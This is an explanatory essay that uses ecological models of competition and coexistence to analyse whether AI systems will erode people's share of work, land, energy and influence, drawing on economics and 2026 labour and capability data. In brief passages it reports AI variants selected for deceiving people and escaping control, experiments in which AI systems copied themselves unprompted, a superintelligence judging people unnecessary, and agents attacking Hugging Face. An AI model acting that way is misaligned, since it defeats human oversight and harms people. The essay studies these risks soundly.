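The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he expects this to give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Selection needs only variants, some resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers copy and modify the models that do best. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems will have reason to cooperate with people only while people can offer them something in return. His argument is about which traits will spread and does not address how far people and AI systems depend on the same resources.

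The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Quillette article, answered Hendrycks in a paper with Simon Friederich. They argue that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild, because developers choose which systems to copy and can select for docility and obedience. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger people if they reproduced without human supervision and competed freely.

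Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They also see risks in breeding. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which makes the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Any imperfect control over reproduction also favours the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

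According to the release, people and AI systems share resources, so an AI system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It would not have to be very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. But sharing resources leads to exclusion only if the gap in competitive ability is too large for the niche difference to offset, so supporting the claim requires estimates of both.

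Boudry thinks that Müller and colleagues overstate how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they accept that evolution did not produce this ability. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful, but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also addresses measurement, deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

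*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that AI systems copy themselves. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies and governments that kept people in their old roles would lose ground to rivals that replaced people with AI.

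In this account, institutions compete, and people lose their place because the winners no longer need them, much as a species suffers when a partner species stops depending on it.

### The case for mutualism

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that a more intelligent species naturally eliminates a less intelligent one. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction, and that many of the animals that died out were more intelligent than plants. Extinctions usually follow changes in the environment. When one species causes another's extinction, it is by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or the other's habitat.

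None of these applies to AI today, according to Richards and colleagues. AI systems cannot maintain themselves without people, who supply their energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it needs people, as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and would therefore protect them. Richards and colleagues therefore expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

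The biology in this argument is only partly right. The glucose users in Ara−3 and the whitefish of the Alpine lakes disappeared for reasons other than being outcompeted by a rival. But Richards and colleagues' own list includes competition for resources, which is the likely cause of the loss in Ara−1. Extinction is also a late sign of trouble, because a weaker competitor declines long before it disappears.

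Mutualism can also break down, as it did between yeast and the *Lactobacillus plantarum* strains that had evolved alone. Richards and colleagues accept that AI's dependence on people is conditional. They write that a superintelligent AI might decide people were unnecessary if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction all ran without them. They expect reaching that point to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they expect people to have several chances to intervene along the way.

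Others expect something milder than exclusion. According to *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Its examples from nature leave out pairs that ended in exclusion, the same bias that Hausch and colleagues identified in field studies. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the biologists Rainey and Hochberg describe a possible future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

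*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a mutualism of this kind under different levels of governance. With too little governance, one side could dominate, and with too much, neither side developed freely. Chakraborty built mutual benefit into the equations, so the simulations can inform how to keep a mutualism stable but give no evidence that one will arise.

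### What abundance would mean

Counting individuals works for people, but it would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people could lose their income and influence while their numbers stayed the same. People's share of income, land or electricity would show a decline sooner.

Counting AI systems is harder because one model can run as thousands of identical copies, which its owner can start or stop within minutes. Computing capacity or electricity use would give a steadier figure. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of agents that adds new members by completing cyber tasks. If the agents collaborate, the population grows only above a certain size, so one that would die out if it started with ten agents might grow if it started with a thousand. The invasion growth rate is then a poor guide, as it was for the species in Barabás and colleagues' work that need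 a minimum density of their own kind.

The invasion growth rate doesn't apply well to people either. A finch population grows when it has more seeds, but human birth rates have fallen in most countries as incomes have risen. AI capacity grows mainly because customers and investors pay for it. The nearest economic equivalent is whether people could increase their share of income again after it had become very small.

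### What people and AI systems share

Electricity and land are the clearest shared resources. Data centres need power and sites, and people need power for their homes and land for their food. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows. According to *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, individuals that need energy coexist peacefully only while resources are abundant. This is a stricter condition than Chesson's, which does not require abundant resources.

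A finch that eats a seed leaves one fewer for its competitors, but an AI system that completes a paid task may create more paid work. For example, a company that writes software more cheaply may sell more of it and hire people to install it. An ecological model with a fixed supply of resources would therefore overstate how much work people lose, unless AI systems took the new tasks as well.

Influence over institutions is closer to a fixed quantity, since AI systems gain a share of the decisions only if people give up some of theirs. It also affects the other resources, because laws determine who may own land, how much electricity a data centre may use and which jobs require a human. Ecological models usually treat each resource as a separate supply, so a finch that gets more of one seed does not gain control over the others.

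### What could keep them apart

Several differences could give people something that AI systems do not take:

| Difference | How it protects people | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily work | Machines are worse at many physical tasks | Cheaper and more capable robots |
| Legal rights | Only people can vote, and many laws protect them | New laws, or people who hand their decisions to AI systems |
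| Preference for people | Some customers want a human to do the work | Customers who stop caring, or who have no money |
| Dependence on human-run industry | AI systems need people to supply power and chips | Full automation of the supply chain |
| Physical needs | Machines do not need oxygen or food | Demand from machines for the land and energy that produce food |

The body of law that reserves some things for people also makes them more expensive to hire. Employers must pay people at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the incentives to replace workers.

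Improvement in AI erodes customers' preference for people less than it erodes other niche differences, because no machine, however good, can satisfy a customer who specifically wants a human singer. The amount of such work depends on how much money the customers have. People could earn a living by serving one another, but they would still have to buy land and electricity, and AI companies could bid against them for both.

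Physical needs might separate humans and AI systems more completely. According to *Pan-Evo*, water and oxygen damage machines, but machines can tolerate a wider range of temperatures and radiation than people can. The places that suit machines best are therefore scarce on Earth but common on the Moon and Mars. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* likewise suggests that machines might leave the Earth to people. This would lower niche overlap only if the machines moved. At present, the power stations, chip factories and customers that AI systems rely on are all on Earth.

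AI's dependence on human-run industry is not a niche difference in the formal sense. If people help AI systems while AI systems harm people, one competition coefficient is negative and ρ is undefined, as it was for some of the mites Fragata and colleagues studied. A model of this relationship would have to track benefits and harms separately.

### Where the terms have no counterpart

Competitive ability, κ, is the hardest term to apply to humans and AI systems. Tests of AI ability measure something like the harvest in MacArthur's model, but they don't measure what each individual needs to replace itself. A person needs food, housing and about two decades of upbringing, while another copy of an AI system needs computer time and electricity. Prices express both sets of needs in the same unit, so cost is a better stand-in for κ than any test score.

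Heritability has no real counterpart in AI systems, because engineers can redesign a system directly, without waiting for useful variants to appear and spread. An AI system that exists in only a few copies can therefore improve quickly, unlike a small population in Mougi and Nishimura's model.

People and AI systems are also not two separate populations, because people own the AI systems. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* expects hybrids, such as a company with a human owner but machine-run operations. Its owner would profit while people without control of AI lost their jobs and became poor. Much of the apparent competition between people and AI may therefore be between people who own AI systems and people who don't. *Instrumental succession* recommends serious study of merging humans with AI. A merger would end the division between the two competitors, as interbreeding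 did for the sticklebacks of Enos Lake.

### Comparative advantage

A difference in comparative advantage may survive however good AI becomes. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output by doing that task than the other party would, even if the other party does every task better. Trade can then benefit both.

Suppose an AI system running on one server can produce either 100 contract summaries or 20 translated pages in an hour, and a person can produce either 1 summary or 2 pages. The AI is 100 times as fast at summaries and 10 times as fast at translation. But it gives up five summaries for every page it translates, while the person gives up only half a summary, so the person has a comparative advantage in translation. Each hour the person spends translating frees six minutes on the server, which is enough for ten more summaries.

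Now suppose that server time costs $200 an hour. No employer will pay the person more than $20 an hour, because $20 buys enough server time to translate the same two pages. In general,

highest wage = (server time that replaces an hour of the person's work) × (price of server time)

Let the person need at least $6 an hour to live on. The table gives the highest wage as the AI gets faster at both tasks:

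| Speed of the AI at both tasks | Server time that replaces an hour of the person's work | Price of an hour of server time | Highest wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 6 minutes | $200 | $20 |
| Twice as fast | 3 minutes | $200 | $10 |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 minutes | $200 | $5 |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 minutes | $100 | $2.50 |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 minutes | $800 | $20 |

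The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row, because the AI always gives up five summaries per page and the person gives up half of one. Yet in the third and fourth rows the wage is below $6. An employer would still gain by hiring the person, but the person could not live on the pay.

The AI improved equally at both tasks, so in ecological terms its κ has risen and ρ has stayed the same. Any difference in the mix of skills, however small, creates a comparative advantage. Chesson's condition for coexistence is stricter, because the niche difference must be large enough to make up for the gap in competitive ability. So comparative advantage can last indefinitely while coexistence does not.

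The $6 could change, however. If AI made food and housing much cheaper, a person might live well on $5. The person is in trouble only if the wage falls faster than the cost of living.

The last row is the hopeful case. The price of server time rises if there is more valuable work than the computers can do. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that a limited supply of computing could keep people in well-paid work even if AI did every job better. But the result depends on why computing is scarce. Suppose that $2 of the person's $6 pays for the land that grows their food, and that computing is expensive because land for power stations is short. Suppose also that the price of server time and the rent on land both double each time the AI doubles in speed. The wage stays at $20, but over four doublings the cost of living rises from $6 to $8, $12, $20 and then $36. If computing were expensive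 because chips were short instead, the rent would not have to rise.

### What economists expect, and Yudkowsky's objection

The economist Pascual Restrepo arrived at a similar limit on wages in 2025 by considering a future in which AI can do all economically valuable work and computing capacity keeps growing. Wages then approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Someone who keeps earning $20 an hour would receive a shrinking share of a growing economy without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose economic influence, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

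In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that either outcome is possible. They treat work as a collection of tasks that technology automates in order of complexity. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and automation reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, and shortages of things that nobody can produce more of, such as land in the example above, may make the fall worse.

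Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2024 to using comparative advantage as reassurance. The principle shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that the weaker party's work is worth more than the resources that keep it alive. Horses are the usual example. They could still pull loads after engines arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of keeping them. A much stronger party may also gain more by taking the other's land than by trading.

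One reply is that people, unlike horses, own land, houses and shares, and could live partly on the income from them. People can also trade with one another. Those who kept their land, tools and power supply could go on doing so, because an AI that translates a million pages an hour does not make a farmer's field less fertile. Governments could help by reserving land and energy for human use.

These replies answer the argument about wages, but each assumes that people will keep their property and legal rights, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They argue that people shape laws partly because economies and states need them, and that people would have less power to defend their property once that need was gone.

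### The erosion argument

The argument that continual improvement in AI would wear away whatever lets people coexist with it has six premises:

1. People and AI systems depend on some of the same limited things, including electricity, land, paid work and influence over institutions.
2. People keep enough of these because AI systems cannot do some of what people do, or because AI systems need people.
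3. Competition between companies and between states rewards AI systems that do more of what people do at a lower cost.
4. AI systems keep improving, and no trade-off or ceiling stops them before the differences in premise 2 are too small to protect people.
5. People do not improve at a comparable rate, and new differences do not appear as fast as the old ones disappear.
6. Laws, ownership and deliberate choices do not keep enough land, energy and influence in human hands once AI systems no longer need people.

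If all six hold, people's share of these things shrinks until they lose control of their institutions and, in the worst case, can no longer meet their basic needs.

Richards and colleagues argue that premise 1 does not hold at present, because people supply AI systems with everything they use. But AI systems can still compete with people for the electricity that people provide, just as livestock compete with people for grain. AI systems' dependence on people protects people as a group, but it may do little for someone whose power bill has doubled.

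Boudry's case for domestication counts against premise 3. If developers and customers reward obedience, competition won't necessarily favour systems that displace people. But an obedient AI can still replace a worker if its owner wants it to. Domestication therefore addresses the fear that AI systems will seize resources for themselves better than the fear that employers will stop needing people.

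Premise 4 requires only that κ1/κ2 rise above 1/ρ, not that AI overtake people at everything. If the ratio stopped rising below that level, people would persist, though perhaps with much less than before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. There is no example in biology of a competitor that improved in every respect without a trade-off.

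Premise 5 would be false if there were an endless supply of harder tasks, as in Korinek and Suh, or new niches of the kind that *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some now live in animals' guts. But no better competitor took over the bacteria's old habitats, so the case shows only that new forms of life need not remove old ones.

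Much of the disagreement is about premise 6. If laws reliably reserved enough land and energy for people, people could persist even if the other five premises were true, because AI systems could not use those resources however capable they became. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* gives a reason to doubt that laws would do this. It describes two states run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends more on technology and resources, grows stronger and may take over the first. An agreement between states could limit such competition, and Müller and colleagues call for centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. But people would need influence to obtain and keep such protections, and under premise 1 influence is one of the things they share with AI.

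## Whether AI improvement is eroding those differences

The erosion argument includes two testable claims about AI systems. The first is that they keep getting better relative to people, which would raise the competitive ability ratio, κ1/κ2. The second is that they take on more of the work that once only people could do, which would raise niche overlap, ρ. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a system that halves the cost of writing software may still be no use to a nurse. Researchers have measured ability far more often than overlap, and they have only begun to look for losses among workers.

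### How fast AI systems are improving

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measure, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people need. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long the system works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

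*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last value is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show its limit. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

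On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

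AI systems do much less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, compared with tasks of about 40 hours on METR's suite.

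The gap between benchmark and real-task performance is wider at higher reliability. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from measuring task length by the time METR's testers take. They start each task with no background knowledge, and an expert in the field might need only a tenth of their time. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, so real ability is improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

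There is some evidence that AI systems are speeding up their own improvement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and were sure that faster growth in computing had not caused it.

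Outsiders can't check this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it to speed up their own research. METR acknowledged that its comparison period may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

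The cause matters because the earlier calculation of how long a niche difference lasts assumed a constant doubling time. If each doubling of κ1/κ2 took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would take only twice as long as the first, and a large niche difference would provide little extra time. One increase in pace at one developer does not establish this pattern.

### Why a time horizon is not a competitive ability ratio

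With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that calculation would give people 3.6 months at an overlap of 0.5 and about a year at an overlap of 0.1. Neither figure is meaningful, because a horizon, like any test score, doesn't measure costs. A system whose horizon doubles from one week to two can attempt harder work, but it may cost more per task, and the longer horizon is no advantage if nobody needs work of that length.

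Time horizons also provide no starting point for the calculation, which began with two evenly matched competitors. METR's scale measures tasks by the time people need to complete them, so it has no value at which a person and an AI system are equally capable. The choice of measure also matters, because a 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace amounts to five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the reported pace.

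Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has an interval scale, as temperature does. One more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial gain or a very large one. Scores can therefore show that one system is better than another, but not how many times better, which κ1/κ2 requires.

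A simple calculation shows that an agent's success rate is only loosely tied to its value. Suppose a person who could do a task in three hours first lets an agent try, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Person's average time per task | Output compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
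| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.42 times |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 times |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% raises output by only a third. Once the agent always succeeds, a longer horizon adds nothing on this task until checking gets faster. Checking does seem to be a real limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

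The price of a fixed capability is also an imperfect proxy for κ. It usually falls as chips and software improve, but it covers only tasks that AI systems can already do, and it leaves out what people need to live on. Once a model is cheaper than a person at some task, further price drops have more effect on how much of that work customers buy than on who does it.

Buyers also rarely keep using AI of the same capability. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at customer prices, 62% more than in September. If the price of processing a page of text falls by 90% while agents process 20 times as many pages per task, each task costs twice as much. Monperrus (2026) argues that people can therefore still be cheaper for some digital work, such as skimming a 40-page report for its main point, because they skip most of the text. He offers little data beyond a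 reference to Microsoft workflows in which agents cost more than staff.

### Which kinds of work AI systems do

Niche overlap depends on the range of work AI systems do. Suppose there are four equally valuable kinds of work and people are equally good at all of them. In MacArthur's model, an AI system that does only one kind has an overlap with people of 0.5, so people could persist until it was twice as good a competitor as they were. If it does two kinds equally well, overlap rises to 0.71 and the limit falls to 1.41. With three kinds the limit is 1.15, and with all four there is no niche difference left. Each new kind of work therefore lowers the limit, even if the system gets no better at the kinds it already does.

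OpenAI's results are still uneven across tasks. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown by task with broader categories from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, so some rows may overlap. A training run is the long computation that produces a model.

| Work at OpenAI | Share that agents complete without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
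| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

AI systems have improved most visibly at coding, yet the lowest rate in the table is for a kind of coding. This doesn't mean that whole occupations are either safe or lost.

Judgment is the clearest remaining gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training is likely one reason. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check success at once, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because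 it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

Most benchmarks miss this gap because a computer must be able to score the answers. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's earlier tasks involved no dealings with other people, seldom required careful use of a limited resource and rarely punished mistakes. These demands are common in paid work and may help protect people. Scores on such tasks could therefore rise with almost no change in overlap.

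But the protection may be temporary. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every field follows a similar exponential trend, the fields where AI systems now do badly are only some number of doublings behind. If judgment improves more slowly because developers can't train for it in the same way, the gap will last longer. A few tests at one date can't distinguish between these possibilities.

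None of these measurements cover physical work. Anthropic's economists published interviews with 58 American companies in November 2026, and Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes one example, a dental office that used an AI agent to answer late-night calls. The agent replaced voicemail, and the dentists still did the dental work. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* similarly treats a nurse's job as a bundle of tasks that AI may leave unchanged, assist, automate or add to. On this view, a job can lose some tasks and survive, though with fewer people doing it if demand does not grow.

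AI has also increased the overlap between people's work inside companies. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that non-technical staff at Anthropic went from two coding sessions a month with agents in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a working sales tool in three to four hours. Programmers thus face competition from colleagues who use AI as well as from AI itself.

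Counting the tasks people give AI would be a more direct measure of its range. Anthropic's Economic Index does this for Claude users in hundreds of occupations. But the index covers only one developer's users, so the mix of tasks could widen just because the mix of customers did. Even a perfect count would not be enough to calculate ρ, which also depends on how much of people's income comes from each task.

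### What has happened to workers

A weaker competitor declines long before it disappears, so AI could be displacing people even without mass unemployment. The decline is likely to appear first among new workers, because employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people.

Anthropic's own staff fit this description. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its technical departments since early 2025. A third of the machine learning managers and a fifth of the software engineering managers who answered a survey said they had hired less because of AI, but a company growing very fast may also prefer experienced recruits for other reasons. The number of technical hires still rose, though sales, finance and recruitment grew faster.

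The 58 companies, all Anthropic customers, gave a similar account. Only two said AI had eliminated a role and someone had lost a job as a result, and ten had hired more people because of it. But about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and nine had cut contracted work such as outsourced programming and customer support. These answers depend on managers' guesses about what they would have done without AI. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the proportions do not represent American business as a whole.

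Across the wider economy, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI could explain the gap, but so could the fact that many of these jobs are in software and other office work, where employers hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Companies may also have moved junior work abroad. The AI explanation would be stronger if the fall were confined to tasks that AI does well, at firms that use it heavily, and weaker if firms that do not use AI had a similar fall.

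An attempt to fit ecological equations directly to an economy has not settled the question. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, fitted the Lotka-Volterra model to China's AI investment and total wages from 2016 to 2023 and concluded that AI investment raises pay. Their conclusion may be right, but the model provides little evidence for it. They had only eight yearly values for each series, and both series mostly rose over the period. Their equations imply that total wages would grow about 88-fold in a year from a low starting point, while real growth averaged about 10% a year. The equations also imply a long-run level of AI investment of 187 billion yuan, below the 214 billion already reached in 2023.

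### Whether people are moving to other work

When brown anoles arrived, green anoles moved higher up the trees within three months, long before their toepads evolved. Workers can also switch tasks without any inherited change. Some of the 58 companies moved staff towards tasks that models still do poorly. At Anthropic, hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of interactive AI sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

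Evidence of this kind has the same weakness that Schluter and McPhail's criteria address in studies of character displacement. A workforce can shift to different work because the same people changed tasks or because the employer recruited different people. In the second case, the workers AI displaced have not moved to a new niche, and they drop out of the employer's records. To distinguish the two cases, a study would have to follow individuals after they lost work, including the contractors nine of the companies stopped using.

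Supervising AI may also be a precarious niche, just as living on the citrate users' by-products was for the glucose users in Lenski's experiment. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which leaves people plenty to do now. But this waiting also gives developers a strong reason to make agents that need less input, and monitoring training runs is already the task OpenAI's agents do best.

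Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, modelled people who make online content competing for an audience with an AI system that learns from that content. The system's output is α·s^β, where s is the total amount people produce, α measures how efficiently the system uses this data, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how fast its output grows with more data. Each side's share of the audience equals its share of the content. Yao and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the competition has exactly one stable outcome, in which human creators keep producing.

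A simplified version shows how much the stability matters. Suppose the audience is worth 100, β is one half, and each unit of human content costs 0.5 to make. People produce content until a unit earns what it costs.

| AI efficiency, α | Human content | AI content | Human share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 54 | 146 | 27% |
| 40 | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 80 | 6 | 194 | 3% |

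Human creators never disappear entirely, because when human content becomes scarce, the AI has less to learn from, so the next human piece earns more. A rare competitor recovers in much the same way under Chesson's condition. But the human share still shrinks towards zero as the AI improves.

Even the survival of human creators depends on the assumption that the AI needs fresh human work. If it could draw on stored material and produce 250 units whatever people did, the first human unit would earn 0.4, less than it cost, and nobody would make it. Yao and colleagues justify their assumption with studies in which models that train mostly on AI output get worse. They also caution that their model suits frequent, low-effort posts better than the arts.

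### Who chooses the direction of improvement

If AI development resembles domestication, as Boudry argues, developers and buyers could choose systems that assist people rather than replace them. The evidence so far is mixed. The interviewed companies mostly used AI to produce more rather than to cut spending, which favours assistance. But 80 of the 100 tools they described building with AI automate tasks that people had done by hand. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount.

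Developers have also chosen to improve what is easiest to train, so AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. This leaves people the work that is hard to check, but only as a by-product, and a better training method could end it. Developers can also change direction quickly. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and the growth picked up after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Because developers can choose what to improve, present evidence does not settle how quickly the differences between people and AI will erode.

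### People who use AI

Unlike a finch, which gains nothing from a rival's better bill, a person can use a better AI system. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1 times, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1 times and deals per salesperson 1.7 times. In a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, the adopters' output rose sharply after adoption. These gains are evidence against the premise that people do not improve at a rate comparable to AI.

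It is less clear how much they slow erosion. More code does not necessarily mean more useful software, and TechRadar notes that agents' apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. By August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, so much of the extra output comes from the AI. A person keeps the gain only while someone still needs that person to direct the AI.

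The benefits also go to people who have the tools and the standing to use them. If one engineer with agents does the work of three, that engineer becomes more competitive, while the two the company did not hire are worse off. AI assistance therefore slows erosion for its users and can speed it up for the people they compete with.

### Skills without the usual trade-offs

Organisms usually lose some of one ability when they gain another, but every copy of an AI model has all the model's skills. There is no sign in the measurements that gains in one field reduce ability in others. METR's trends rise in several fields together, and OpenAI's agents improved on both short and long tasks.

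Growth in spending may be hiding trade-offs between skills. Loeuille and Rohr pointed out that a trade-off can be absent while energy is plentiful, and AI developers have been spending more on computing every year, which pays for many improvements at once. If spending levelled off, developers might have to choose between skills. Until then, copying and the apparent lack of trade-offs speed up the erosion of differences. The evidence is indirect because it comes from general trends, not from tests of whether training a model for one skill weakens another.

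### Scarce computing power

The supply of computing affects how much work is left for people, as the example of comparative advantage showed. An agent budget of $2,400 a day would come to more than $500,000 over a year of 220 working days, though OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices. The tenth of its researchers who used agents most used at least $23,000 worth a day in October, about twice the September figure. Few employers could afford to replace ordinary staff at such rates, so for now the cost of computing slows erosion outside the richest companies.

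METR's researchers saw no major obstacle in computing, data or algorithms to continued progress over the next 12 months. They changed their minds about this several times during the study and expressed little confidence in the conclusion.

The economic scenarios that Anthropic's team modelled suggest that AI's effects on workers depend heavily on how fast the economy grows. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than any economy has known, knowledge workers lose pay and job prospects while society as a whole becomes far richer. Different assumptions about AI's ability and adoption would give different results.

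### Roles that laws reserve for people

A law that requires a human judge, doctor or pilot could stop AI improvement from eroding the difference in that role for as long as people enforce it. The state laws, White House agreements and congressional bills that Mother Jones describes concern independent audits of AI developers and do not reserve work for people. Outside researchers still get access for audits only when a company allows it.

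Workers sometimes protect a role even when no law does. One of the 58 companies tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate. Such resistance depends on how hard the workers are to replace. Five of the companies said they had pushed out staff who refused to use AI tools.
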